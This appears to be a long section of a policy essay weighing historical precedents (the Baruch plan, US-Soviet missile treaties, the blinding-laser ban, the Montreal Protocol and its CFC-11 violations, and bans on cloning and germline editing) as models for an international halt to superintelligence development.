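In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. In March a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a plan for controlling them. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, supplied many of the ideas. The committee thought that inspecting national programmes would fail, because the same uranium and plants can serve reactors or bombs, and every government would be tempted to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. It proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and dangerous plants. If a government seized one of these plants, everyone would know at once that it intended to make bombs.

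Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June. He kept international ownership and added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the order. He proposed a treaty that would ban making or using atomic weapons and require every country to destroy its stock within three months after it took effect. Governments would pass laws to punish violators, committees would discuss methods of control, and the veto would stay. In 1947 the Soviet Union also offered periodic inspections of declared plants, but it still refused international ownership.

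The order of steps in each plan left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had the only bombs and could back out. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In the summer of 1946, President Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American gun until the United States was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. That July the United States tested two bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic commission approved a version of Baruch's plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union was expected to veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

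Historians disagree about whether any version of the American plan for international control of atomic energy could have succeeded. Acheson thought that Baruch's talk of punishment had almost certainly wrecked any chance of Soviet agreement. Barton Bernstein argues that neither government would take the risks that the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Washington, alarmed by the discovery of Soviet atomic spies, offered terms it expected Stalin to refuse. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, thinks that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the West offered. The archives support Holloway on Stalin's intentions, since Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945. But nobody offered him the Acheson-Lilienthal plan without Baruch's additions, so the archives can't show how he would have answered it.

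Townhall is therefore only partly right that the leading country would not trade its lead for a promise. The United States did offer to give up its bombs, but as the last step. The order of steps would be easier to settle in a halt, because nobody has a superintelligence to destroy and the United States and China could stop large training runs on the same day. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose also keeps the veto that Baruch wanted to remove, because its Executive Council decides by consensus. That makes it easier for both countries to sign but harder to enforce against either.

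### Missile treaties from 1972 to 2010

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first treaties on long-range missiles in 1972, after both had built enough weapons to destroy each other.

| Treaty | Main limit | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | No increase in long-range missile launchers | National technical means | Five-year term; both sides kept to it for some years afterwards |
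| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | National technical means | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 2,250 launchers and bombers each | National technical means | Never ratified; the United States dropped its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001, and national technical means | The United States withdrew in 2019, after Russian violations |
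| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules | Inspections, data exchanges and national technical means | Expired in 2009 |
| SORT, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads each | No system of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads each | Inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 | Expired in February 2026 |

The early treaties needed no inspectors because satellites could count missile silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to count. But SALT I limited launchers and not warheads, just as the Washington treaty had set no limit on the number of cruisers. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and the American strategic arsenal roughly doubled during the 1970s.

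Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so the later treaties required inspectors. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The inspectors chose a missile, the hosts opened its nose, and the inspectors counted the warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect the design. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the INF, START and New START systems had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Baker also found that every strong system followed a weaker one. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to them.

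Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told Michigan Public (2026) that each side had about 12,000 warheads aimed at the other at the height of the Cold War. The treaty's limit of 1,550 is 87% lower, but it covered only deployed warheads and counted each bomber as carrying just one. Including stored and retired weapons, the United States and Russia still have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Each side was also giving up a surplus, since the warheads it kept could still destroy the other. Modest cheating was therefore tolerable, because a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed little.

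### Why the missile treaties ended

The ABM Treaty survived Soviet cheating. American satellites found an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against North Korean and Iranian missiles that the treaty did not allow. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* traces American concern to North Korea's 1998 test of a long-range missile, which came just after a national commission had warned about such missiles.

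Cheating helped end the INF Treaty. Russia tested a forbidden cruise missile, and the United States formally accused it of a violation in 2014, but five years of complaints did not bring Russia back into compliance. Both governments also disliked that the treaty left China free to build the missiles they had given up, and Russia had complained about this as early as 2007. Verification worked, since American intelligence found the missile even after inspections had ended, but the United States had no good way to make Russia give it up.

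New START ran into trouble over the war in Ukraine and over China. Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty over Western support for Ukraine. The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* (2026) notes that he did not withdraw from it, and that it allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used in 2021.

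In *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Arbatova, Perkovich and van Hooft blame the decline of nuclear arms control on new technologies, contests among several powers, and domestic politics that punish compromise, and they suspect that the old system may be beyond repair. The contests among several powers matter most for a halt. Scharre and Lamberth likewise credit much of the success of Cold War arms control to the fact that there were only two great powers, and they say the ABM Treaty collapsed in a "multipolar world". MIRI's plan would also start with two governments.

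### What has replaced New START

No binding agreement has replaced New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the offer did not include verification. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never answered. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" one instead (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

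American officials met Russian officials in Geneva on 23 February and planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to a Reuters report on the Bulgarian site Fakti.bg (2026). The United States wants China in any new nuclear treaty. China replies that its arsenal, a little over 600 warheads, is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and that those two countries should cut first. Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals too.

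On 19 November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration. It repeated the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) says that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it. According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

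The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (December 2026) calls the declaration useful but far from enough, and reports that no negotiations are under way in any format. It adds that the five recognised nuclear powers made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held a regular dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* predicts that both Washington and Moscow will deploy more weapons. Trump described the difficulty at Shenzhen: "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

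### The ban on blinding lasers

Trump's remark suggests that states might find it easier to ban a weapon before anyone has it. In October 1995 the members of a UN convention on inhumane weapons adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such a weapon in war, although a Chinese company had shown a portable laser at arms fairs that year that could injure eyes. The United States dropped its own laser project that autumn. The protocol has no inspectors. No country is known to have made blinding lasers a standard weapon, though many could.

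The ban on blinding lasers is very narrow. Soldiers may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or temporarily dazzle an enemy. The ban covers only damage to "unenhanced vision", so they may also use lasers to destroy cameras. Scharre and Lamberth think blinding lasers would have military value, and that the ban has succeeded partly because it is so narrow. An army that can dazzle or shoot an enemy soldier gains little more from blinding him.

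Governments agreed to the 1899 balloon declaration before the weapon worked, as they did with the ban on blinding lasers, but they abandoned it as soon as aircraft became useful. So the laser ban probably held mainly because the weapon mattered little, rather than because the ban came early. It has also never faced a war between great powers that blinding lasers might have decided. An early ban still has some advantage, since no general has yet built plans around the weapon and no manufacturer depends on it. A ban on superintelligence would also come early, because nobody has built it, but governments expect it to be far more valuable than aircraft looked in 1899.

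### Which weapons states will limit

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of an arms limit depends on how much states want it and whether it can work. How much states want it depends on the weapon's military value weighed against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Military value matters most, which is why states have come close to abolishing chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. A limit is more likely to work if the rule is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can see what the others do, and only a few countries have to agree.

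The survey finds that complete bans usually hold better than rules about when an army may use a weapon. Several treaties required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them, but a submarine had to surface to give the warning, which made it easy to ram or shell, and the rule broke down in both world wars. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to matter little. In wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies more than law does, as it did with gas in the Second World War.

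Scharre and Lamberth write about military uses of AI and do not discuss superintelligence. They think states could limit particular uses, but that banning all of them would be like promising in the late 19th century to fight without industry. A halt to superintelligence is narrower than a ban on all military AI. By their criteria, clear rules and a small number of parties would help it, but states would give up something valuable and secret research would be hard to detect.

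A superintelligence that escaped control would have no military value to the country that built it. If governments expected to lose control, they would have as little reason to want one as Nixon had to want germ weapons. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) rests on this argument. It argues that neither arms reduction nor nonproliferation explains why rival powers would accept a halt, and that a better model is a wartime coalition, such as the alliance of Britain and the United States with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI concedes that critics could say the threat from superintelligence is not clear, external or defeatable, but expects it to become clearer with time. Most of the coalitions it lists formed after a war had begun. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, allied with Stalin only after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

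## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made chemical companies stop selling something profitable. In that respect it is a closer precedent for a halt to superintelligence than arms treaties are, because a halt would mostly take a product away from private companies rather than weapons away from governments. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, Scher (2025) names this as a key difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

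Chemists working for General Motors developed the gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 for use in refrigerators. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, so manufacturers also used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam, and to clean electronics.

### From the 1974 warning to the ozone hole

In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift upwards for years until strong ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

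Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom, so a single atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it forms a harmless compound.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the industry attacked the theory. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they were harmful. Many consumers stopped buying spray cans before the government acted. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans, and Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. The American ban was easy to accept because other propellants, such as butane, were cheaper. But manufacturers kept finding more uses for CFCs in cooling, foam and cleaning, and by the mid-1980s world production had returned almost to its 1974 peak.

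Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes it as a stepping stone that obliged countries to cooperate on future rules but did not require cuts. Two months later, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. American satellites had also recorded the loss, but NASA's software marked the low readings as probable errors.

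Negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, and the aircraft measurements that tied it to chlorine came out about two weeks later. Advocates of a halt can fairly cite this as a precedent for acting without proof, since nobody can prove beforehand what a superintelligence would do. However, the hole was a large, measured loss of ozone that caused widespread alarm, and governments had decades to respond.

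### Dated cuts that members could tighten

Two dozen countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to freeze their use of the five main CFCs at 1986 levels, cut it by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998. The protocol limited production and also consumption, which it defined by a sum:

consumption = production + imports − exports

Officials could therefore work out a country's consumption from the records of a few factories and its customs service, without counting refrigerators.

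Halving CFC production would not have saved the ozone layer, because the gases stay in the air for decades. The protocol's members tightened the limits repeatedly as the evidence and the substitutes improved.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Rich countries' deadline moved up to 1996; first limits on HCFCs, a substitute that does less damage to ozone |
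| Montreal, 2007 | Faster phase-out of HCFCs, by 2020 in rich countries and 2030 in poorer ones |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cuts in HFCs, a later substitute that spares ozone but warms the climate |

The protocol lets a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for chemicals it already covers. These decisions bind every member without new ratification, although in practice members have reached them by consensus. MIRI's draft agreement has no such majority vote.

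Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person had ten extra years to comply with each step. They argued, reasonably, that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage.

### Making it pay to join

The ozone layer protects everyone, including people in countries that go on using CFCs, so each government was tempted to free ride. Factory owners could also have moved production to a country outside the agreement. The drafters dealt with both problems by restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They later stopped importing goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. They also considered barring goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but judged that impractical.

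The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how trade penalties of this sort can change a country's choice. Suppose, in a simple example along the lines of his argument, that a country saves 10 by staying out of the treaty, because it avoids the cost of replacing CFCs. It gets roughly the same ozone layer whether or not it joins. But staying out also means losing trade with members, which costs it 30 times the share of its trade partners that have joined.

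| Share of trade partners inside | Cost of staying out | Saving from staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | Stay out |
| 20% | 6 | 10 | Stay out |
| One third | 10 | 10 | No difference |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | Join |
| 90% | 27 | 10 | Join |

If all countries are alike, this produces two stable outcomes, one in which no country joins and one in which all do. No country wants to join first, but once more than a third have joined, each new member raises the cost of staying out until the rest join too. A treaty with such penalties therefore needs enough members at the start. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, which they had done by January 1989.

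A fund can lower the threshold by covering part of the cost of compliance. If it pays 6 of the 10 that compliance costs, staying out saves only 4, and joining is worthwhile once 4/30, or about 13%, of trade partners are inside. Members created such a fund, the Multilateral Fund, in 1990. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post on the treaty's design, argues that the fund is the part that "gets least attention and does the most work". It was aimed mainly at China and India, which were industrialising and doubted the treaty. The fund started at $160 million for three years, with another $80 million if those two joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

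Trade pressure also seems to have mattered. South Korea, which exported many goods that relied on CFCs, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not in the UN, but it followed the schedule anyway to avoid the trade penalties. These penalties were credible because members gained by imposing them. If they had kept trading with outsiders, their own producers would have lost business to factories that the treaty did not bind.

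MIRI's penalty for outsiders, the loss of access to AI chips, would be severe for a country that imports all its chips and much lighter for China, which makes some of its own. The gain from staying out matters even more. If it were 100 in the example instead of 10, joining would not be worthwhile with any number of members, because the penalty never exceeds 30. A government that shared Scher's view of superintelligence as self-destructive would need no penalty, because it would gain nothing by staying out.

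### What the United States expected to gain

The United States, which led the push for deep cuts, needed little persuasion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the costs and benefits to Americans of following the protocol, with and without the rest of the world, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Other countries also comply | The United States acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 |
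| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

Most of the estimated benefit was the dollar value of preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Such estimates depend heavily on how economists value a life and discount the distant future. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. The United States, the largest user of CFCs, would have gained about 65 times what it spent by acting alone, so it could come out ahead without trusting any other country.

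Some officials in Ronald Reagan's government did not want the treaty. Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan, who had had skin cancers removed, sided with the negotiators.

The United States would gain no such benefit from halting AI development alone, because a Chinese company might soon catch up and, by MIRI's reasoning, a Chinese superintelligence would be as deadly to Americans as an American one.

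### DuPont's change of mind

DuPont looked for substitutes in the 1970s but gave up around 1980, because no customer would pay more for a new chemical while CFCs were legal. In 1986 the company said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. Some European officials suspected the Americans were pushing for a ban so that DuPont could sell its replacements. In March 1988 a scientific panel led by NASA found that ozone had thinned over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

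DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in about $600 million in 1987, only about 2% of its sales, and it was well placed to make their replacements. HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, cost several times as much per kilogram, but the refrigerant is such a tiny part of the price of a refrigerator that customers hardly noticed.

### The hidden CFC-11

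Violations began early. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought so many CFCs into Miami that customs officers reportedly ranked them second only to cocaine by value among smuggled goods. In 1995, Russia told the other members that it could not meet the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its exports but did not expel it, and richer countries paid to close its plants, which stopped production around the end of 2000.

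The most serious case came after the ban was supposed to be complete. Countries had reported that nearly all CFC production had ended by 2010, except for CFCs used as raw material to make other chemicals. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make insulating foam, was falling in the air only about half as fast as before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter.

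Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, so the rise in emissions might have come from gas that companies had made legally. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* tested this by modelling how much gas remained in those stocks and how quickly it escaped. The model could not reproduce the rise after 2012 using only the production that countries had reported, which meant that someone was making new CFC-11.

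In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues found part of the source using air samples from the islands of Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan. When the wind blew from certain directions, the samples contained sharp spikes of CFC-11. The researchers traced the polluted air back with weather models and found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* puts eastern China's share of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions at about 60%. It also notes that the region released more of two related chemicals, which suggests that factories there were producing CFC-11 as well as using it. Nobody has located the source of the rest, partly because many industrial regions have no measuring station near them.

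The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had meanwhile sent investigators to Chinese foam manufacturers. Several manufacturers admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but raided factories, closed some producers and prosecuted offenders.

In 2021, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below the average of the previous five years, roughly back to the level before the rise. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found the same year that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. The rise had gone undetected for about five years, but it was over within about a year and a half of the first report. Other members imposed no penalty on China and did not need to, because the offenders were small firms that the Chinese government had its own reasons to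 stop. Exposure did much less to stop the Soviet germ weapons programme, where the government itself was the offender.

The five-year delay in discovering the illegal CFC-11 production did little lasting harm. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimated that ten years of such production for foam would delay the hole's recovery by a few years. If global emissions had continued at 67,000 tonnes a year, the delay in recovery would have been well over a decade. By MIRI's reasoning, a halt to superintelligence would have no such margin for late detection, and a laboratory that broke it would leave nothing in the air for a monitoring station on a distant island to sample.

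### Recovery and the treaty's gaps

Every country has joined the protocol, and members have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The last full UN assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue (World Meteorological Organization, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

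The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The hole was small in 2025, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

Some of the remaining danger comes from uses that the treaty permits. Negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that such uses would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found both assumptions wrong in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*. According to Down To Earth's article on the study, *Repair delayed* (2026), these uses grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, about 3.6% now escapes, and the resulting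 emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

Chemicals that the protocol does not cover can also slow the ozone layer's recovery. China's emissions of one of them, the common solvent dichloromethane, rose from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. If global dichloromethane emissions stayed at their 2019 level, they could delay Antarctic ozone recovery by around five years compared with no such emissions.

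HCFCs and then HFCs replaced CFCs, and members later restricted both substitutes, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The target for HFCs is an 80% cut in consumption by 2047 (KT Press, *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*, 2026). So far the cuts are on course. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and nearly all members have met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

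The monitoring and funding behind this record are under some strain. Scientists have measured much more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members responded by asking for more analysis and encouraging countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on new monitoring stations, though Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported a WMO warning in September that the ability to track ozone recovery was disappearing. They also set the fund for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years, and nearly half of the new total is unspent money from earlier years. The EIA had estimated that poorer countries would need at least $1.23 billion.

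### Whether AI has a substitute

Supporters of a halt cite the protocol because every government accepted it and it bound private industry. In his talk, Scher uses it to show that such a treaty is possible, but he warns his audience not to conclude that one would be normal or easy. The protocol is strong evidence for that limited claim, because governments ended a profitable trade on a fixed timetable, before scientists were certain, and poorer countries joined once richer ones offered to pay.

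The history partly supports critics' objection that chemical companies had a cheap substitute and superintelligence has none. Governments acted first on spray cans, where the alternative was cheaper, and the largest producer backed limits when it expected to sell replacements. But in 1987 no company was selling a replacement for the CFCs in refrigerators on a commercial scale. Companies finished developing one because the treaty was about to make the old product illegal.

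Supporters of a halt reply that people would keep the AI they have. MIRI's draft leaves existing models and specialised systems legal, and Scher would allow small experiments too. Article I of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids signatories from permitting work that materially advances towards superintelligence, which is narrower than a ban on all AI.

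 signatories from permitting work that materially advances towards superintelligence, which is a narrower ban than one on AI as such.

This reply works better for people who use AI than for the companies that build it. Someone who relies on a current model to translate or write software could keep using it, much as families could still keep food cold after refrigerators stopped using CFCs. But a CFC-free refrigerator fully replaces the old one, whereas today's AI can't deliver the scientific and economic gains that people expect from much more capable systems. A government that agreed to a halt would give up those gains, and no existing product replaces them.

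Much more money is also at stake in AI than there was in CFCs. Scher puts the CFC market at around $10 billion when the protocol was agreed and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion in 2025. The first figure is yearly sales and the second is a company's value, which may be why he guesses that the AI industry is only about thirty times bigger. Losing CFCs cost DuPont about 2% of its sales, while a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells little except AI. A freeze would protect today's leading companies from newer rivals, and some might come to like that, but their investors have paid for growth that a freeze would rule out.

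Leaving existing AI in use would also create an exemption like the one for raw materials, which looked harmless in 1987 and grew for decades. Scher said that allowing everything except large training runs suits a world where nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. If someone had, he said, the rules would have to change what they ban and what they allow.

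## Human cloning and germline editing

The members of the Montreal Protocol ended an existing trade. Human cloning and heritable gene editing resemble superintelligence more closely in one respect, because governments began banning them before anyone had a safe, working product. No inspectors enforce these bans, and hardly any treaties require them.

Reproductive cloning means making a child with the same genes as someone who already exists. Heritable genome editing, often called germline editing, means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the child carries the change and can pass it on. Doctors already edit genes in patients' blood or liver cells, but patients don't pass those changes on to their children.

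### How cloning works and how often it fails

In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an udder cell of an adult ewe. They removed the chromosomes, which held nearly all the DNA, from an unfertilised egg and fused the egg with the udder cell. An electric pulse made the egg start dividing as a fertilised egg would, and a surrogate ewe carried the embryo to birth.

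Most cloning attempts fail because chemical marks on an udder cell's DNA and the proteins around it switch off the genes the cell does not need. The egg has only hours to clear those marks and usually clears too few. Many clones die as embryos, many pregnancies miscarry, and some newborns have fatal defects.

| Animal and year of report | Embryos transferred | Surrogate mothers | Young that survived |
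|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, 1997 | 29 (from 277 eggs) | 13 | 1 |
| Dog, 2005 | 1,095 | 123 | 1 |
| Macaque, 2018, from a fetus's cells | 79 | 21 | 2 |
| Macaque, 2018, from an adult's cells | 181 | 42 | 0 |
| Macaque, 2024, from a fetus's cells | 11 | 7 | 1 |

Of the animals cloned so far, macaques are the most relevant because they are the closest to humans. The Shanghai team that cloned them in 2018 treated the eggs to help clear one kind of epigenetic mark. Even so, when the team used cells from an adult, 22 of the 42 surrogates became pregnant, only two gave birth, and both babies died within hours. Anyone who wanted to clone himself or a dead relative would need the method to work with adult cells, and no honest doctor could offer it to a woman with those results.

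Breeders accept worse odds when cloning animals. A pet owner can have a dog cloned for about $50,000, and polo teams ride clones of champion horses. In 2013 a team in Oregon grew cloned human embryos for about a week, long enough to extract stem cells. Nobody has shown that a cloned human was ever born.

### Predictions that cloning was inevitable

In the late 1990s many people were confident that someone would soon clone a human. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, went through old issues of the magazine WIRED for a 2024 essay. In 1998 Richard Seed, a physicist who had promised to clone a human before any law could stop him, wrote there that "If I don't do it, someone else will." A cover story in February 2001 predicted that someone would clone a human within 12 months. It quoted Michael Bishop, the president of a cattle-cloning company called Infigen, who had no doubt that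 someone was already doing it and thought it was "too bloody easy". At the end of 2002, a religious group that believes aliens created humanity announced the birth of a cloned baby, but it never presented the baby.

Karpf blames these failed predictions on a romantic idea of science, in which a lone genius breaks the rules and everyone else has to adapt. Cloning a person would have taken a team, which would have had to deceive its university's ethics board for years and risk every member's career on a method that had needed 277 tries to produce one sheep. Such research also depends on public money, because venture capitalists rarely pay for basic science. President Clinton cut off federal funds for human cloning within weeks of the announcement of Dolly, and on this view the field could hardly do without them.

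Both parts of this explanation make cloning a poor guide to AI. Private companies already pay for AI development, and researchers who work on it gain standing and money instead of losing their careers. Karpf still applies his lesson to AI, arguing that people who call artificial general intelligence inevitable are avoiding the question of whether anyone should want it. That is a fair reply to people who say AI is inevitable without giving reasons, but it does not show that the reasons others give are bad.

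### National bans and a failed treaty

The Council of Europe opened a protocol banning human cloning for signature in January 1998, and about two dozen countries have ratified it. In late 2001, a British court found that the country's older rules on embryos did not cover cloned ones. A few weeks later, Britain passed a law that made placing a cloned embryo in a woman punishable by up to ten years in prison. Japan had adopted a similar penalty the year before, and dozens of other countries now have bans.

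The United States has never passed a national ban on cloning babies, although almost everyone in Congress opposed the practice. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 that would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research. Many senators supported that research, and the Senate passed neither bill. Some states have their own laws, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that nobody may try to clone a baby without its permission.

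Disagreement over research cloning also prevented a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a worldwide ban on cloning babies, a practice no government defended. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning too. In 2003 a committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It asks governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain and China voted against it and continued to allow research cloning.

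Governments that agreed on the danger failed to agree on a treaty because some of them also wanted to ban related research. Scher and colleagues would face a harder version of this problem, because their plan depends on banning research into training methods and they can't simply drop that ban to win votes.

### He Jiankui's experiment

Gene editing became much easier after 2012, when scientists showed how to use the CRISPR-Cas9 system. A strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. The enzyme sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and an embryo may end up with a mixture of edited and unedited cells.

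He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, edited the genes of embryos that became children. He recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and offered them fertility treatment. He aimed to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people of European descent have no working copy of the gene and resist infection. Twin girls were born in the autumn of 2018, and a third child followed in 2019.

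The children had no medical need for the edits, since clinics can wash the virus out of sperm. The edits also did not work as planned. Neither twin had the natural mutation that protects people, and one still had a normal copy of the gene, so she is probably not resistant.

Nobody caught He Jiankui during his experiment. On 25 November 2018 a journalist at MIT Technology Review found his plan in a Chinese register of clinical trials, and he then announced the births himself, days before a summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He had told several foreign scientists about the experiment, and some objected. Although they were free to speak, unlike the staff of Biopreparat, none of them made it public before the children were born, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on whistleblowers.

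In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, and found that they had forged ethics papers. He Jiankui was sentenced to three years in prison and fined 3 million yuan, and his colleagues received lighter sentences. China had previously relied on guidelines without criminal penalties for this work. Since March 2021, implanting edited or cloned embryos has carried a prison sentence of up to seven years.

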